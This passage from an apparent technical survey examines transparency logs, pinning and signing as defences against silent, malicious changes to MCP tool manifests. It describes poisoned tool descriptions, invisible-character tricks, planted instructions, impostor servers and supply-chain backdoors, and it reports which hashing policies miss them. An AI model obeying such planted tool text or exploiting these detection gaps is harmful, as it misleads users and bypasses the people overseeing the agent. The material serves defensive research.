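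*Proposal* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019) introduced the checksum database, a public log of the `go.sum` lines for every publicly available module. It defines correct code as "the same code everyone else downloads", regardless of who wrote it. Authors therefore need no signing keys, and even they cannot replace a version's code once the log has an entry for that version.

Suppose a developer adds version 1.5.2 of some module to a project:

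1. The `go` command asks the database for that module and version.
2. If the log has no entry yet, the database's server fetches the module itself and adds one.
3. The server returns the entry, its position and a checkpoint that covers it.
4. The `go` command verifies that the entry is in the log, and that the checkpoint is consistent with the last one it saved.
5. It compares the logged hash with the hash of the code it downloaded.

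The build stops if a check fails, or if it can't reach the database or get an entry from it. Otherwise, an attacker could get altered code accepted by blocking the connection. Developers can exempt private modules or turn the checks off, but they have to do so explicitly.

Browsers avoid requesting proofs from logs because each request would reveal a visit to a website. The `go` command reveals a module's name and version to the database's operator, but only when a developer adds or upgrades a dependency. During ordinary work, `go.sum` is already complete, so the command doesn't contact the database.

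Google runs the database, so it could in principle still present a split view. Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations vouch for each version, with clients accepting the majority's answer, but decided that this would cost much more and still wouldn't reveal an attack by a dishonest majority. They chose one log and made it harder for the operator to target a particular client. The server publishes the tree's hashes in fixed blocks called tiles. Clients download complete tiles, so a dishonest operator can't work out the size of a client's last checkpoint from its requests and use that to recognise the client. Companies can also run proxies that relay the database, and a client that fetches the latest checkpoint through somebody else's proxy can check whether it and the proxy have received the same log.

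According to the Go Blog, the finished system is meant to ensure that everyone uses the same code for a given version. The tide service's manifest could not go into such a log in its current form, because it has no version number to link a hash to.

### A backdoor that everyone received

Even when everyone receives the same code, that code can be malicious. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a module named `boltdb-go/bolt`, a name chosen to resemble the popular database module `boltdb/bolt`. It contained a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

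The attacker published the backdoored code on GitHub as version 1.3.1. In November 2021, Google's module mirror, which the `go` command downloads from by default, stored a copy. The attacker then changed the version label on GitHub to point to clean code. Anyone who reviewed the module there found nothing wrong, but developers who installed it still got the backdoor from the mirror. The backdoor went unnoticed for more than three years.

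Boychenko's account covers GitHub and the mirror but not the checksum database, whose role here is inferred from its design. If somebody looked up version 1.3.1 before the attacker changed the label, the database's log recorded the hash of the backdoored code and kept it. The mirror's copy matched that hash, so victims saw no warning. A developer who downloaded the clean code directly from GitHub would have got an error.

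Reviewers missed the attack because they read a different copy of the code from the one users installed. A reviewer of the tide service could make the same mistake by reading the manifest in its public source code while the live server sends a different one. On the other hand, the attacker could remove the malicious code from GitHub but not from the mirror, so the evidence was still there in 2025. Boychenko considers unchangeable versions a net benefit for security, because an attacker who takes over a publisher's account cannot silently replace code that people already use.

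Nobody can delete the log entry, so warnings have to be published elsewhere. Go's vulnerability database now lists the module as malicious, but a matching hash in the checksum database comes with no warning.

### Signatures tied to a login

Sigstore logs signatures instead of versions, and it avoids the long-lived private keys that publishers can lose or leak. Sigstore's *Threat Model* sets out the procedure:

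1. The publisher's signing program creates a new pair of keys, and the publisher logs in with an account from a provider such as Google or GitHub. An automated build can use an identity from its build service.
2. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, verifies the login and issues a short-lived certificate that links the identity to the public key. The certificate also goes into a Certificate Transparency log of Sigstore's own.
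3. The program signs the software. It can then throw the private key away.
4. The program sends the signature, the certificate and the software's hash to the Rekor log, which returns a signed time.

The time is needed because the certificate soon expires. With it, someone who installs the software a year later can still confirm that the publisher signed it while the certificate was valid.

The person or program that verifies the signature also needs the identity of the expected signer. Sigstore can establish that someone logged in as `user@example.com` signed a file, but not that this person was authorized to release it.

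An attacker who controlled Fulcio could impersonate any publisher. Controlling Rekor would be less useful to the attacker, who could then make a signature from an expired certificate look timely or deny that a genuine signature exists. Sigstore's analysis assumes that several monitors use gossip to compare what Rekor shows them, so detecting split views depends on a kind of exchange that browsers hardly ever adopted.

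### Attestations that few installers check

Package registries use Sigstore for attestations, which in this case are signed statements about where a package came from. GitHub introduced them for npm, the JavaScript registry, in April 2023 (GitHub, 2023), and PyPI, the Python registry, followed in November 2024 (PyPI, 2024). When an automated build service publishes a package, the attestation names the source repository and the build script.

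PyPI verifies attestations when a publisher uploads them and rejects any that fail. Its staff had found that neither PyPI nor users could verify many of the older signatures on its packages. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* requires inclusion proofs from both Rekor and Fulcio's certificate log.

Most of the work of producing attestations is automatic. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), publishers who already used PyPI's login-based publishing probably didn't have to change anything. Yet *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, a study of packages as of May 2026, found adoption of only 2.0% to 6.6% in npm, PyPI and the registries for Rust and Ruby. Without an attestation, outsiders may have little other information about a release. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) notes that npm names the account behind every release, but PyPI names a publisher only for uploads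 with attestations.

Users also have to check the attestations. npm users can do this with a separate command, `npm audit signatures`. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* reports that neither pip nor uv, two common Python installers, checks attestations during installation. A Python package with no attestation, or with one from the wrong publisher, therefore installs normally. Certificate authorities started logging certificates when Chrome threatened to reject unlogged ones, and the `go` command similarly stops the build when a check fails. Python installers don't refuse packages this way, which may partly explain the low figures.

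A client that did check could remember who published a package before. PyPI gives the example of `sampleproject`, whose releases come from the GitHub repository `pypa/sampleproject`. If a new release came from `pypa/evil-sampleproject`, or had no attestation, the client could raise an alarm. The client would need to compare the certificate field that names the project's own source, because the main identity in the certificate is a different repository when the project uses a build script from there.

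### The same code or the same signer?

Go's log fixes the code of each version, whoever released it. Sigstore identifies the signer, who is free to sign something else tomorrow. The difference shows in what each would accept, assuming that nobody has split the log and that the Sigstore client insists on the publisher's identity:

| Event | Go's checksum database | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher replaces the code of an existing version, for everyone or for one victim | Rejected | Accepted if the publisher signs the new code |
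| A thief who can upload, but cannot sign as the publisher, releases a new version | Accepted | Rejected |
| A thief who can also sign as the publisher releases a new version | Accepted | Accepted, but the publisher can find the signature in the log |
| The publisher releases a malicious new version | Accepted | Accepted |

The attack in the third row happened on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious npm files across 42 TanStack packages, all with valid attestations. SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, explains that the attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated process ran their code with too many privileges, which let them plant files in a cache that TanStack's release process also used. When the release process next ran, the planted code took that process's login token from memory and used it to sign and publish the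 packages.

The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release script and the build service, so a client that required all three would still have accepted the packages. SLSA argues that stricter separation between builds would have blocked this route. Independent parties could also rebuild packages from source and compare the results. Unusually, the build runs that published the packages had ended in failure. An alert for packages published by failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours, but standard tools for verifying attestations don't check whether the run failed.

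### Rekor's redesign

Sigstore's developers rebuilt Rekor in 2025, mainly to make it cheaper and simpler to run. They announced a trial version in April (*Rekor v2*) and the production version in October (*Rekor v2 GA*). Like Go's database, the new version serves its tree as tiles, which ordinary web caches can store and deliver.

The new version of Rekor adds entries in batches, so publishers wait a few seconds for a response. The response contains an inclusion proof, which they should keep with the signature. The original Rekor returns a signed promise of inclusion, much like an SCT, and a client that wants the proof has to ask for it. Certificate Transparency uses promises to avoid long delays, but Sigstore's developers thought a proof was worth a wait of a few seconds.

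The developers also removed features. A separate service now signs timestamps, and the log accepts only two types of entry, far fewer than before. They removed the search index but plan a replacement whose answers users can verify. They also intended to have witnesses sign the log's checkpoints, but this wasn't ready for the October release.

Sigstore planned to switch the public service to the new version by default, but has dropped that plan for the foreseeable future because the switch would break older client programs, and a later move to quantum-resistant signatures will break them again. Projects can still opt in. For example, NVIDIA's AICR software signs to the new log by default, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*.

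### Looking up the current value

Neither Go's log nor Rekor can prove that an entry is the latest of its kind. Key transparency, a related design for encrypted messaging, is built to show the current value for a given name.

In a messaging service, the name is a user and the value is that user's public encryption key. If Alice asks for Bob's key and the service gives her its own key instead, the service can read her messages to Bob. To make this detectable, the service keeps a tree in which each name has a single place, calculated from the name. It signs the root of each new version of the tree. When Alice asks for Bob's key, she also gets a proof that the key she received is at Bob's place under the current root. Because Bob has only one place in the tree, the service cannot prove two different keys for him under one root. The tree also lets the service prove that a name has no entry.

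Bob's app looks up his own entry in each new version and warns him about any key he didn't add. As with the Mog registry, he doesn't have to read anyone else's entries, but a separate mechanism has to rule out split views, in which the service shows Alice and Bob different trees.

With manifests, such a check would help only against outsiders. Bob has no reason to publish a false key for himself, but a tool's publisher may well want to deceive its users. If the tide service's developers turned malicious, the check would be useless, because the poisoned manifest would be exactly what they expected to find.

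### A standard for any signed statement

Go's log holds module hashes, and Rekor holds software signatures. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a more general system called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The IETF published the architecture in June 2026 as the standard RFC 9943. SCITT covers signed statements about any product, including lists of software components, test results and security reviews.

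To use SCITT, the tide service's developers would sign the manifest, or a hash of it, along with identifiers for themselves and the tide service. They would send the resulting *signed statement* to a *transparency service*, which runs the log. The transparency service verifies the signature and applies its *registration policy*, the conditions for admitting a statement. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a *receipt*, a signed inclusion proof. The developers attach the receipt to the statement, and a host can verify the receipt without contacting the transparency service.

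A registration policy can be as loose as accepting every submission from an authenticated sender. But the service has to put the policy in its own log and apply the latest version, so that auditors can repeat the check for any entry. Birkholz and colleagues compare statements that have receipts to SCTs in Certificate Transparency. However, a SCITT service has to register a statement before it releases the receipt, whereas a Certificate Transparency log may issue an SCT before it adds the entry.

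A receipt shows that the issuer made the statement, not that the statement is true. Issuers can register some statements and withhold others, so Birkholz and colleagues warn recipients not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. The recipient's software has to enforce this. An issuer can replace a statement by registering a newer one with the same identifiers, but the recipient has to look for the newer one, since the old receipt contains no reference to it.

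The SCITT standard calls a split view *equivocation*. It requires a log design that rules this out, so that everyone with access sees the same statements in the same order, but it does not prescribe a method. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but support for consistency proofs is optional, and the standard does not require clients to gossip or witnesses to sign. A service may use protections such as trusted hardware or agreement among several computers. Anyone who adapts SCITT to AI agents therefore has to choose a protection against split views.

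An operator could hide an inconsistency by always showing auditors a clean branch, so Birkholz and colleagues are too optimistic in writing that "any Auditor with read access" can easily pinpoint one. SCITT allows an issuer to register one statement with several services and attach all the receipts. If a host required receipts from two independent services, both operators would have to cooperate to hide a poisoned manifest from the public.

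The standard's rules on stolen keys are also less strict than browsers' rules. Chrome may reject everything from a certificate log whose signing key has leaked, but a SCITT service may roll its log back to a point before the theft, switch to a new key and issue new receipts. Entries after that point disappear from the service's log, so anyone who wants to know what the thief registered needs a copy of the log made before the rollback.

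## Can pinning and signing catch a changed tool without a public log?

A host that pins approved manifests, by storing their hashes, can detect a change without a public log. This would have been enough for the tide service, because the host would have held back the new description before the model read it. A log monitor can detect a bad entry only after somebody has logged it, when agents may already have acted on it. Pinning also needs no help from the tool's publisher, works for a company's private servers, and doesn't reveal which tools a user has.

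Several programs do this. mcpseal launches each server the user has configured, hashes every tool's name, description and input schema, and writes the hashes to a file named `.mcp-lock.json`. Developers can keep this lockfile with their project's code, so a team shares the same approvals. mcpseal then sits between the host and the servers and blocks any tool that no longer matches its recorded hash. A wrapper from Trail of Bits, mcp-context-protector, pins the configuration it first receives and requires manual approval for updates. For companies that route all their agents' tool traffic through one point, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies an alert when a tool differs from its stored baseline.

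### Pinning step by step

For the tide service, pinning would work like this:

1. The host fetches the tool list and shows the user the manifest.
2. If the user approves, the host rewrites the manifest in a canonical form, meaning one fixed way of writing the same data.
3. The host hashes the result and stores the hash with the tool's name and the server's identity.
4. Each time the host fetches the list again, it repeats the calculation and compares the hashes.
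5. If they match, the manifest goes to the model. If they don't, the host withholds the tool, shows the user what changed and asks for a new decision.

Step 2 is necessary because JSON, the format that manifests use, allows several ways of writing the same thing. For example, these two lines set the same rule for a number but have different hashes:

```
{ "type": "integer", "minimum": 1.0 }
{"minimum":1,"type":"integer"}
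```

A server might switch from one to the other just because its developers moved to a different programming language. In *MCPS*, a proposed security layer for MCP, Sharif (2026) notes that Node.js writes 1.0 as 1, while Python keeps it as 1.0. Sharif's draft therefore uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the keys, removes spaces between elements and writes equal numbers the same way. The scheme turns both lines above into the second one but doesn't change the wording of descriptions.

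### Which parts of the manifest should the hash cover?

The developer jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, tested this in a small personal project based on the July 2026 version of the protocol. The test applied eight harmful changes and three harmless ones to a set of five tools. The harmful changes were:

- an alteration to the description
- invisible characters that make the description appear on screen in a different order from the one the model reads
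- a new parameter with an outside web address as its default, along with permission to send extra arguments
- a marking that copies a secret argument into the header of a web request, where machines along the route can read it
- a label that calls a destructive tool read-only
- a misleading display title
- an instruction in a field that the protocol doesn't define
- an edit to a remote document that the input schema refers to

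The harmless changes reordered the keys, reorganised the schema without changing what it accepts, and adjusted the spacing in a description.

jkelly-dev1 tried 20 hashing policies, which combined four choices of what to hash with five ways of normalising it first. The table shows eight of them. All eight sort the keys and resolve references within the schema, and half also apply text folding, which collapses spaces, deletes certain invisible characters and replaces some special characters with ordinary ones.

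| What the hash covers | Harmful changes caught | False alarms | Caught with text folding | False alarms with text folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | 2 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Every field the protocol defines | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| The whole object as it arrived | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

Hashing only a tool's name and description covers the same fields a typical approval dialog shows. With text folding, this policy caught one harmful change in eight and raised no false alarms. jkelly-dev1 considers this the worst kind of control to deploy, because nothing would seem wrong to the people running it.

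Sorting the keys and resolving references did not reduce detections, and for the whole object they cut false alarms from three to one. Text folding removed the remaining false alarm, which was about spacing, but it also deleted the invisible characters that one attack relied on. jkelly-dev1 prefers to accept the false alarm.

The official Python developer kit discards any field it doesn't recognise, so a client that hashes the kit's output isn't hashing the whole object and will miss an instruction planted in a discarded field. jkelly-dev1 had to bypass part of the kit to get the original data.

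None of the 20 policies caught the edit to the remote document, because the manifest stayed the same. A host could refuse to pin manifests that refer to outside documents, or fetch those documents and pin them too. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, advises developers moving to the July 2026 revision not to fetch such documents automatically. Following this advice should keep an edited document from silently taking effect in the client, though a reviewer still wouldn't know what the document contains.

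Some existing tools cover too few fields. ai-tool-guard's *MCP* describes a fingerprint of the tool's name and schema, so the rewritten tide description would probably not change it. mcpseal and Sharif's draft add the description, but they leave out the title, the read-only label and any unknown fields. jkelly-dev1 didn't test the combination of name, schema and description. Judging by which fields the eight changes affect, checking those three without folding the text would catch four of the changes.

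The fields they leave out may matter more to the reviewer than to the model. jkelly-dev1 called claude-opus-5 and gpt-5.6-terra 60 times each to compare their behaviour with and without five of the changes. The misleading title, the planted instruction and the secret-copying label made no clear difference to either model. The false read-only label made no clear difference to gpt-5.6-terra, and the task didn't properly test it on claude-opus-5. One reason these fields may matter less to the model is that Anthropic's API accepts only a name, description and input schema for each tool, so the host has to drop the other fields or add them to the description.

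The models did respond differently to the new parameter. Claude refused all six requests, while GPT called the tool all six times and sent an argument that the approved schema didn't include. Neither filled in the outside web address. Six trials per case and one task per change are too few to show how models behave in general, but the results suggest that a host shouldn't rely on the model to catch an altered schema.

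### When does the host check, and which server is it checking?

A host can notice a change only when it fetches the tool list again, and how often it does so depends partly on the caching time the server suggests.

jkelly-dev1 simulated a server that changes a tool soon after the user approves it, and a client that wants to use the tool every 30 seconds, 12 times in all. When the client kept each list for the 300 seconds that the server suggested, it took 300 seconds to notice the change and would have made nine calls to the changed tool in the meantime. When it kept lists for no more than 60 seconds, it noticed after 60 seconds, with one such call. Fetching the list before every call prevented these calls entirely but took 12 fetches instead of two. A server could ask for much more than 300 seconds, since the developer kit's limit is 24 hours.

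For a poisoned description, the delay is less dangerous than it looks from these numbers, because the model keeps reading the approved text until the client fetches the new list. The risk is that the client keeps sending data to a server that an attacker may already control.

The host also has to attach the hash to the right server. In another of jkelly-dev1's tests, a second server reported an approved server's name and offered an exact copy of its manifest. A host that stored approvals under the reported name accepted the impostor, but one that stored them under the server's launch command did not. Model Context Protocol warns clients not to rely on reported names to tell servers apart. For remote servers, a host can store approvals under the web address from its own settings.

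### What signatures add

A changed hash doesn't show who made the change. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose that publishers sign their tool definitions. Each signed definition would include a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, and any change would require a new version. The client first verifies the signature and then decides what to do:

| What the client receives | What it does |
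|---|---|
| A tool it hasn't seen before | Asks the user |
| The approved version with the same hash | Accepts it |
| The approved version with a different hash | Records possible tampering and asks the user again |
| A newer version | Asks the user again |
| An older version | Follows a policy that allows, warns about or blocks it |

If a thief took over the tide service's server but didn't have the signing key, the client could reject the new description without asking the user. The client would need a reliable way to get the publisher's public key. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping keys with the host application or using a trusted registry.

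Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull shows a weakness in their design. A user approves a wallpaper tool, and its provider later changes the server's code to search for financial files and upload them, while the version number stays at 1.0. If the provider doesn't change the tool's definition, the signature and the hash remain valid. The definition can also include a hash of the tool's programming interface, but the code behind an unchanged interface can still do something new. They also propose checking each call against rules about what the tool may access, which might limit the damage.

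In SchemaPin's *Technical Specification*, the client pins the publisher's key instead of the manifest's hash. It accepts any later manifest with a valid signature from that key. Honest updates therefore don't require a new approval, but neither do malicious updates signed by the publisher or by someone who has stolen the key. A publisher who loses the key could also lock out existing users, as with key pinning on the web.

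In Sharif's draft, the client verifies the publisher's signature, then compares the manifest's hash with the one it stored for that tool and web address. A manifest can also name the address that is supposed to serve it, which helps the client spot a genuine manifest on the wrong server. If the hash has changed, the client can alert the user, reject the tool or accept the new version. By default, it alerts the user at the draft's two lower levels of verification and rejects the tool at the two higher ones.

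The draft is far from usable as a standard. Sharif revised it on 21 August 2026, but it still sets up its protections during the handshake that used to open an MCP connection. The protocol's July revision removed that handshake, according to Model Context Protocol, so the draft would need changes to work with current clients.

### What the protocol requires

The July 2026 revision doesn't require hashes or signatures for tool manifests, but it recommends that servers list their tools in the same order when nothing has changed. This is meant to make caching easier, but it would also help a host that hashes the whole list. Clients that connect over the web must also reject a manifest that misuses the new feature for copying arguments into headers. The protocol can therefore require checks on manifests, but its maintainers haven't required any for silent changes.

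SEP-1766, a specification enhancement proposal, would go further by requiring servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). The proposal was still open on 1 May 2026. It isn't in Model Context Protocol's published index, which has entries dated as late as October 2026, so it doesn't seem to have become part of the protocol. The maintainers may not have rejected it, since a proposal without a sponsor becomes dormant after 180 days under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, and a new sponsor can revive it.

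A hash from the server would add little security by itself, since a malicious server can calculate a new one for a poisoned manifest. The host would still have to compare it with the hash the user approved. A common format would make this easier, because a company could approve a hash once and have all its hosts enforce it.

MCP Hangar, which sells software for controlling MCP traffic, is building this without waiting for the proposal. Its developers require an administrator to approve each hash rather than automatically trusting the first version of a tool. Companies can choose whether a mismatch leads to a log entry, a warning or a block. The developers believe the proposal will succeed in some form, but they have a commercial interest in that view because they expect to gain an advantage from being first.

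### Platforms that freeze approved tools

Some platforms pin tools for their users. When an administrator approves a custom MCP server for a company's ChatGPT workspace, ChatGPT stores what OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* calls a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. ChatGPT shows the differences from the approved version and leaves new actions off by default.

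In return, the company has to maintain the snapshot. Calls can fail if the live server no longer matches it, and ChatGPT doesn't notify administrators that a tool needs review, so a server's developer can break a tool without anyone in the company knowing why. A small addition, such as an optional parameter, may cause no trouble.

OpenAI used to freeze the tools in public plugins as well. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez reported that ChatGPT was ignoring a small change to one tool's description. A reply explained that this was intended, because ChatGPT kept using the version OpenAI had reviewed until the developer submitted a new one.

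OpenAI has since relaxed this rule. Under its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI regularly fetches each published server's tool list and runs automated checks on anything new or different. The old definition stays in use until the new one passes and automatically replaces it. This lets developers make honest corrections without a full resubmission, but a poisoned description now only has to pass the automated checks. The requirements don't mention asking users to approve the change. OpenAI also doesn't keep a copy of the server's code, so the developer can immediately change what a tool does.

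Microsoft planned a stricter rule for Windows. According to its *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), servers in the Windows 11 registry would need signed code and could not change their tool definitions while running. Microsoft's *MCP containment* requires servers that run in isolated agent sessions to register a fixed tool list in advance. The publisher could still change the list through an update, but not during a session.

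Docker (2025) introduced commit pinning for its own catalogue of MCP servers. Pinning ties a server to one exact version of its source code, which protects against changes to the program as well as its descriptions. It can't protect against changes to a remote service, because the provider controls the code that is running.

### What a single host cannot know

Pinning relies on the first approval, so it also preserves a description that was poisoned from the start. As jkelly-dev1 notes, pinning proves that a description is unchanged, but not that it is safe. Go's developers added their public log to close a similar gap on first downloads.

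Somebody also has to judge the new text in every update, even if the update is signed. The tool changes that Ameur and colleagues counted average about 51 per server package. Some changes shared a release, but a host that asked users about every change would still interrupt them often, mostly over harmless edits. Users who see frequent prompts may start approving them without reading, much as Cloudflare left noisy certificate alerts off.

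Finally, a host that receives a poisoned manifest from the start can't detect that everybody else receives a clean one. Ameur and colleagues would leave this gap to a transparency log. If hosts refused any manifest that wasn't in the log, the attacker would have to publish the poisoned text where security researchers could find it. An honest publisher could also search the log for versions signed with a stolen key, which a hash stored on a user's machine can't reveal.

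*ADR 011 Tool Signing*, from the MCP security program Assay, combines pinning and signing. It starts from stored hashes of each tool's description and input schema, then adds signatures to show who published the tool and to stop publishers from denying it later. Assay's developers plan to check those signatures against Sigstore's public log, but list this step as pending.

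## Which logs have been proposed or built for agents?

The closest match to a public log of tool manifests is a single paragraph in a study of remote MCP servers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that most servers that responded required a login before they would list their tools. Companies therefore can't scan those tools for poisoned descriptions until they have an account. Sohail suggests that the foundation in charge of MCP consider a "Tool Schema Transparency Log", modelled on Certificate Transparency. For the tide service, it would work roughly like this:

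1. When the tide service's developers deploy a version of the server, they submit its manifests to a public log.
2. The log's operator adds them and signs a new checkpoint.
3. A company's gateway, the program that handles all its agents' tool traffic, logs in to the tide service. During the login, the service returns a hash of its manifests.
4. The gateway checks the hash against the log.

A thief who rewrote the description would have to log the new version to pass step 4, and security researchers could read it in the log without an account.

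Sohail explicitly presents the idea as a direction for further work, not a validated solution, and much of the design is missing. The gateway would need an inclusion proof, which Sohail doesn't mention. It would also have to hash the manifests it receives after logging in, because a dishonest server could return the logged hash and then send different text. Sohail doesn't say who would run the log, who would read it, or how anyone would detect a split view.

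Sohail also proposes that registries publish a hash of each server's manifests, a link to a security scan and the time of the last scan. This would be easier to introduce because the protocol between client and server wouldn't have to change. But an ordinary registry can overwrite these fields, and nobody could prove later that it had.

### Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS), which mainly logs agents' identities and versions, is a much more complete design, and the domain-name company GoDaddy already runs a version of it. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF in April, describes the design. Two of its five authors, Narajala and Habler, also worked on the ETDI proposal for signed tool definitions.

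Courtney and colleagues want to prevent two problems. In the first, somebody tells a company's payment agent to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, but the invoicing agent is an impostor with a similar web address and a valid certificate. In the second, a genuine supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Its certificate stays valid, although the auditors haven't examined the updated software.

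In ANS, each version of an agent has its own name, such as `ans://v1.0.0.tides.example.com`. Any change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number and a new registration. If the tide service used ANS, its developers would register a version as follows:

1. The developers send the registrar their domain name, a version number, at least one address where clients can connect, and a request for an identity certificate. They may also include metadata about the service, which ANS software can translate from an existing file such as an MCP manifest.
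2. The registrar verifies that they control the domain, using the same kind of automated test as website certificate authorities.
3. The registrar obtains an identity certificate for this exact version. The website's ordinary certificate covers the domain and can stay the same from one version to the next.
4. The registrar hashes the metadata, if there is any, and sends a signed record of the registration to the log.
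5. The log's operator adds the record, signs a checkpoint and issues a receipt.
6. The developers publish DNS records that tell clients where to find the log entry.

Anyone can read an agent's history in the log and get proofs without an account. Entries become visible only after a signed checkpoint covers them, so clients don't have to accept a promise of inclusion like a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). In their draft, Courtney and colleagues require the log to operate as a SCITT transparency service, but elsewhere they describe formal SCITT compliance as a future goal.

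These checks might not stop the impostor in the first example. The registrar only has to confirm that an applicant controls a domain, and the impostor controls the similar address. Evidence of which organisation is behind an agent is optional. The real supplier could find the impostor's registration in the log, but would have to be looking for it.

Clients decide how much to verify. At the Bronze level they check only the website's certificate, and at Silver they also check its fingerprint in the DNS. Only Gold includes a log check. A client that needs to contact the log but can't reach it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade, so an attacker who can block the connection could avoid the log check. Go's build tool stops in that situation. An agent can prevent this by supplying its log receipt directly, because the client can verify the receipt offline.

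At the highest level of assurance, the client also checks that the agent's status matches the latest log entry. The client can't use the log's proofs to confirm which entry is the latest, so it has to trust the operator not to withhold a newer one, such as a revocation.

### What the ANS monitor can miss

The metadata hash in step 4 is the part of ANS most relevant to silent changes, but developers don't have to submit metadata. If they don't, the log records that they registered version 1.0.0 but nothing about the instructions that version sends to models.

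The metadata may also omit tool descriptions. In Courtney and colleagues' example, it lists only an identifier, a name and a few tags for each of the agent's functions. Their sample log entry doesn't contain a hash of the metadata, although the matching registration request includes the metadata itself. The omission may be an oversight.

An agent can publish its metadata in a file called a trust card, which can include hashes of other files. If one of those files contained the full tool manifests, the log entry would indirectly cover them too. A monitoring service then makes three checks:

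- The agent's DNS records still exist and are valid.
- The trust card matches the hash in the log.
- The other files match the hashes in the trust card.

All three depend on what the agent publishes in the DNS or at fixed web addresses. An MCP client gets tool descriptions from the server's reply to `tools/list`, and none of these checks covers that reply. The tide service could leave its published files unchanged, send users a poisoned description and still pass. The backdoored Go module escaped reviewers in a similar way.

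Developers could also change the software without registering a new version. The log can prove which version they declared and when, but not which software is running. Courtney and colleagues leave verifying the running software to future work, possibly using hardware that can attest to it. TRACE, an open specification that has joined the Linux Foundation, is meant to provide such hardware-backed evidence for AI agents. Its supporters include AMD, Intel and Microsoft.

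When a monitor finds a mismatch, it can publish a signed report but can't revoke the registration. After enough monitors report the problem, the registrar must confirm it independently before logging a reversible suppression notice, which tells directories to stop listing the agent. These rules keep a malicious monitor from removing a competitor's agent, but a poisoned file could stay in use until several monitors notice it.

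### What if the registrar and the log operator collude?

The log's operator accepts only records signed by a known registrar, and the registrar can't rewrite records already in the log. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that this separation fails if the two collude. They also allow one company to run both the log and the registrar. Anyone who took over that company could then forge registrations without any independent check.

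Their main remedy is to publish the log's checkpoints on a shared ledger. *HCS-27 Standard*, a draft by Snitker, a GoDaddy employee, specifies how to do this on the public ledger Hedera. The log's operator posts each checkpoint as a short message containing the log's size and root hash, along with the previous checkpoint's size and root hash. The log entries and proofs stay off the ledger.

In Snitker's example, the log has grown from 120,000 to 123,456 entries. Readers check that the new message correctly identifies the last accepted checkpoint and that the log hasn't shrunk. An operator who had rewritten an old entry could still pass both checks, because neither compares the contents of the old and new trees. To make that comparison, auditors need a consistency proof, which the operator must provide on request. Snitker warns that operators might withhold these proofs.

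Snitker also warns that an operator could publish conflicting checkpoints in separate message streams, and advises auditors to choose one stream for each log and keep watching it. This protects clients only if they check the same stream. Courtney and colleagues' five-step procedure for high-assurance verification doesn't include checking the ledger, so a client that followed only those steps could accept a false branch signed by a colluding registrar and log operator.

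A public log also can't show whether a registration is genuine. If a registrar forged one and the log's operator added it, everyone would see the same forgery. Courtney and colleagues also propose letting agents use a registrar and a log run by different organisations, but they list a network of multiple registrars as future work.

### From an expired draft to a running service

The IETF draft expired on 15 October 2026, but development continued outside the IETF. On 10 November, the Linux Foundation announced that ANS had become one of its projects, with support from eleven organisations. The specification now has seven documents, including material on auditing the public log and monitoring agents for unauthorised changes. A technical steering committee oversees the work.

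*Verifiable identity for AI agents*, from Agent Name Service (ANS), describes the published specifications as drafts under active development. The project provides code for running a registrar and a log on a developer's own machine. It also provides Go, Rust and Java libraries for adding ANS verification to applications.

According to It's FOSS's *AI Agents Could Get Verified Identities, Courtesy of DNS*, GoDaddy had ANS running months before the Linux Foundation project, using its existing certificate and domain-name systems. On 29 December 2025, GoDaddy (2025) announced a marketplace with what it called the first ANS-verified AI agents. The Linux Foundation reports that the agent directory of AGNTCY, another of its projects, supports verifying ANS identities.

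GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes stricter rules for updates than the April draft. Even a minor version change creates a new log entry, and GoDaddy immediately revokes the old version's identity certificate. The draft lets both versions stay active and sets no deadline for retiring the old one.

ANS is therefore further along than Sohail's proposal, but the evidence of its use concerns identity. None of it shows that clients use ANS to detect rewritten tool descriptions.

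### Recording what agents do

Other designs, including the one in Zhang's *Right to History*, log agents' actions instead of the definitions that guide them. The difference matters in Microsoft's invoice example, where an outside server's new tool description made an agent send invoice data out of the company. If the server had to log its definitions before clients would accept them, somebody could find the new description before an analyst used the tool. A log of the agent's actions would contain no sign of the attack until the agent acted on the description.

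The action log would be more useful for working out the damage, since it could show when the agent called the outside server and perhaps what it sent. But the agent had permission for every step, so the entries might look normal to anyone who didn't already suspect the tool.

The two kinds of log also suit different readers. A publisher already sends its tool descriptions to customers, so it may be willing to make them public. Records of actions can contain customers' data and employees' questions, so a company has good reason to show them only to its own staff and auditors it chooses.

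Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines*, propose a log of tool calls. They use "manifest" for a record of one requested call, not for a tool's definition. Each request goes through five steps:

1. The model produces a structured request that names the task, the tool and the access it needs. The record also includes a timestamp.
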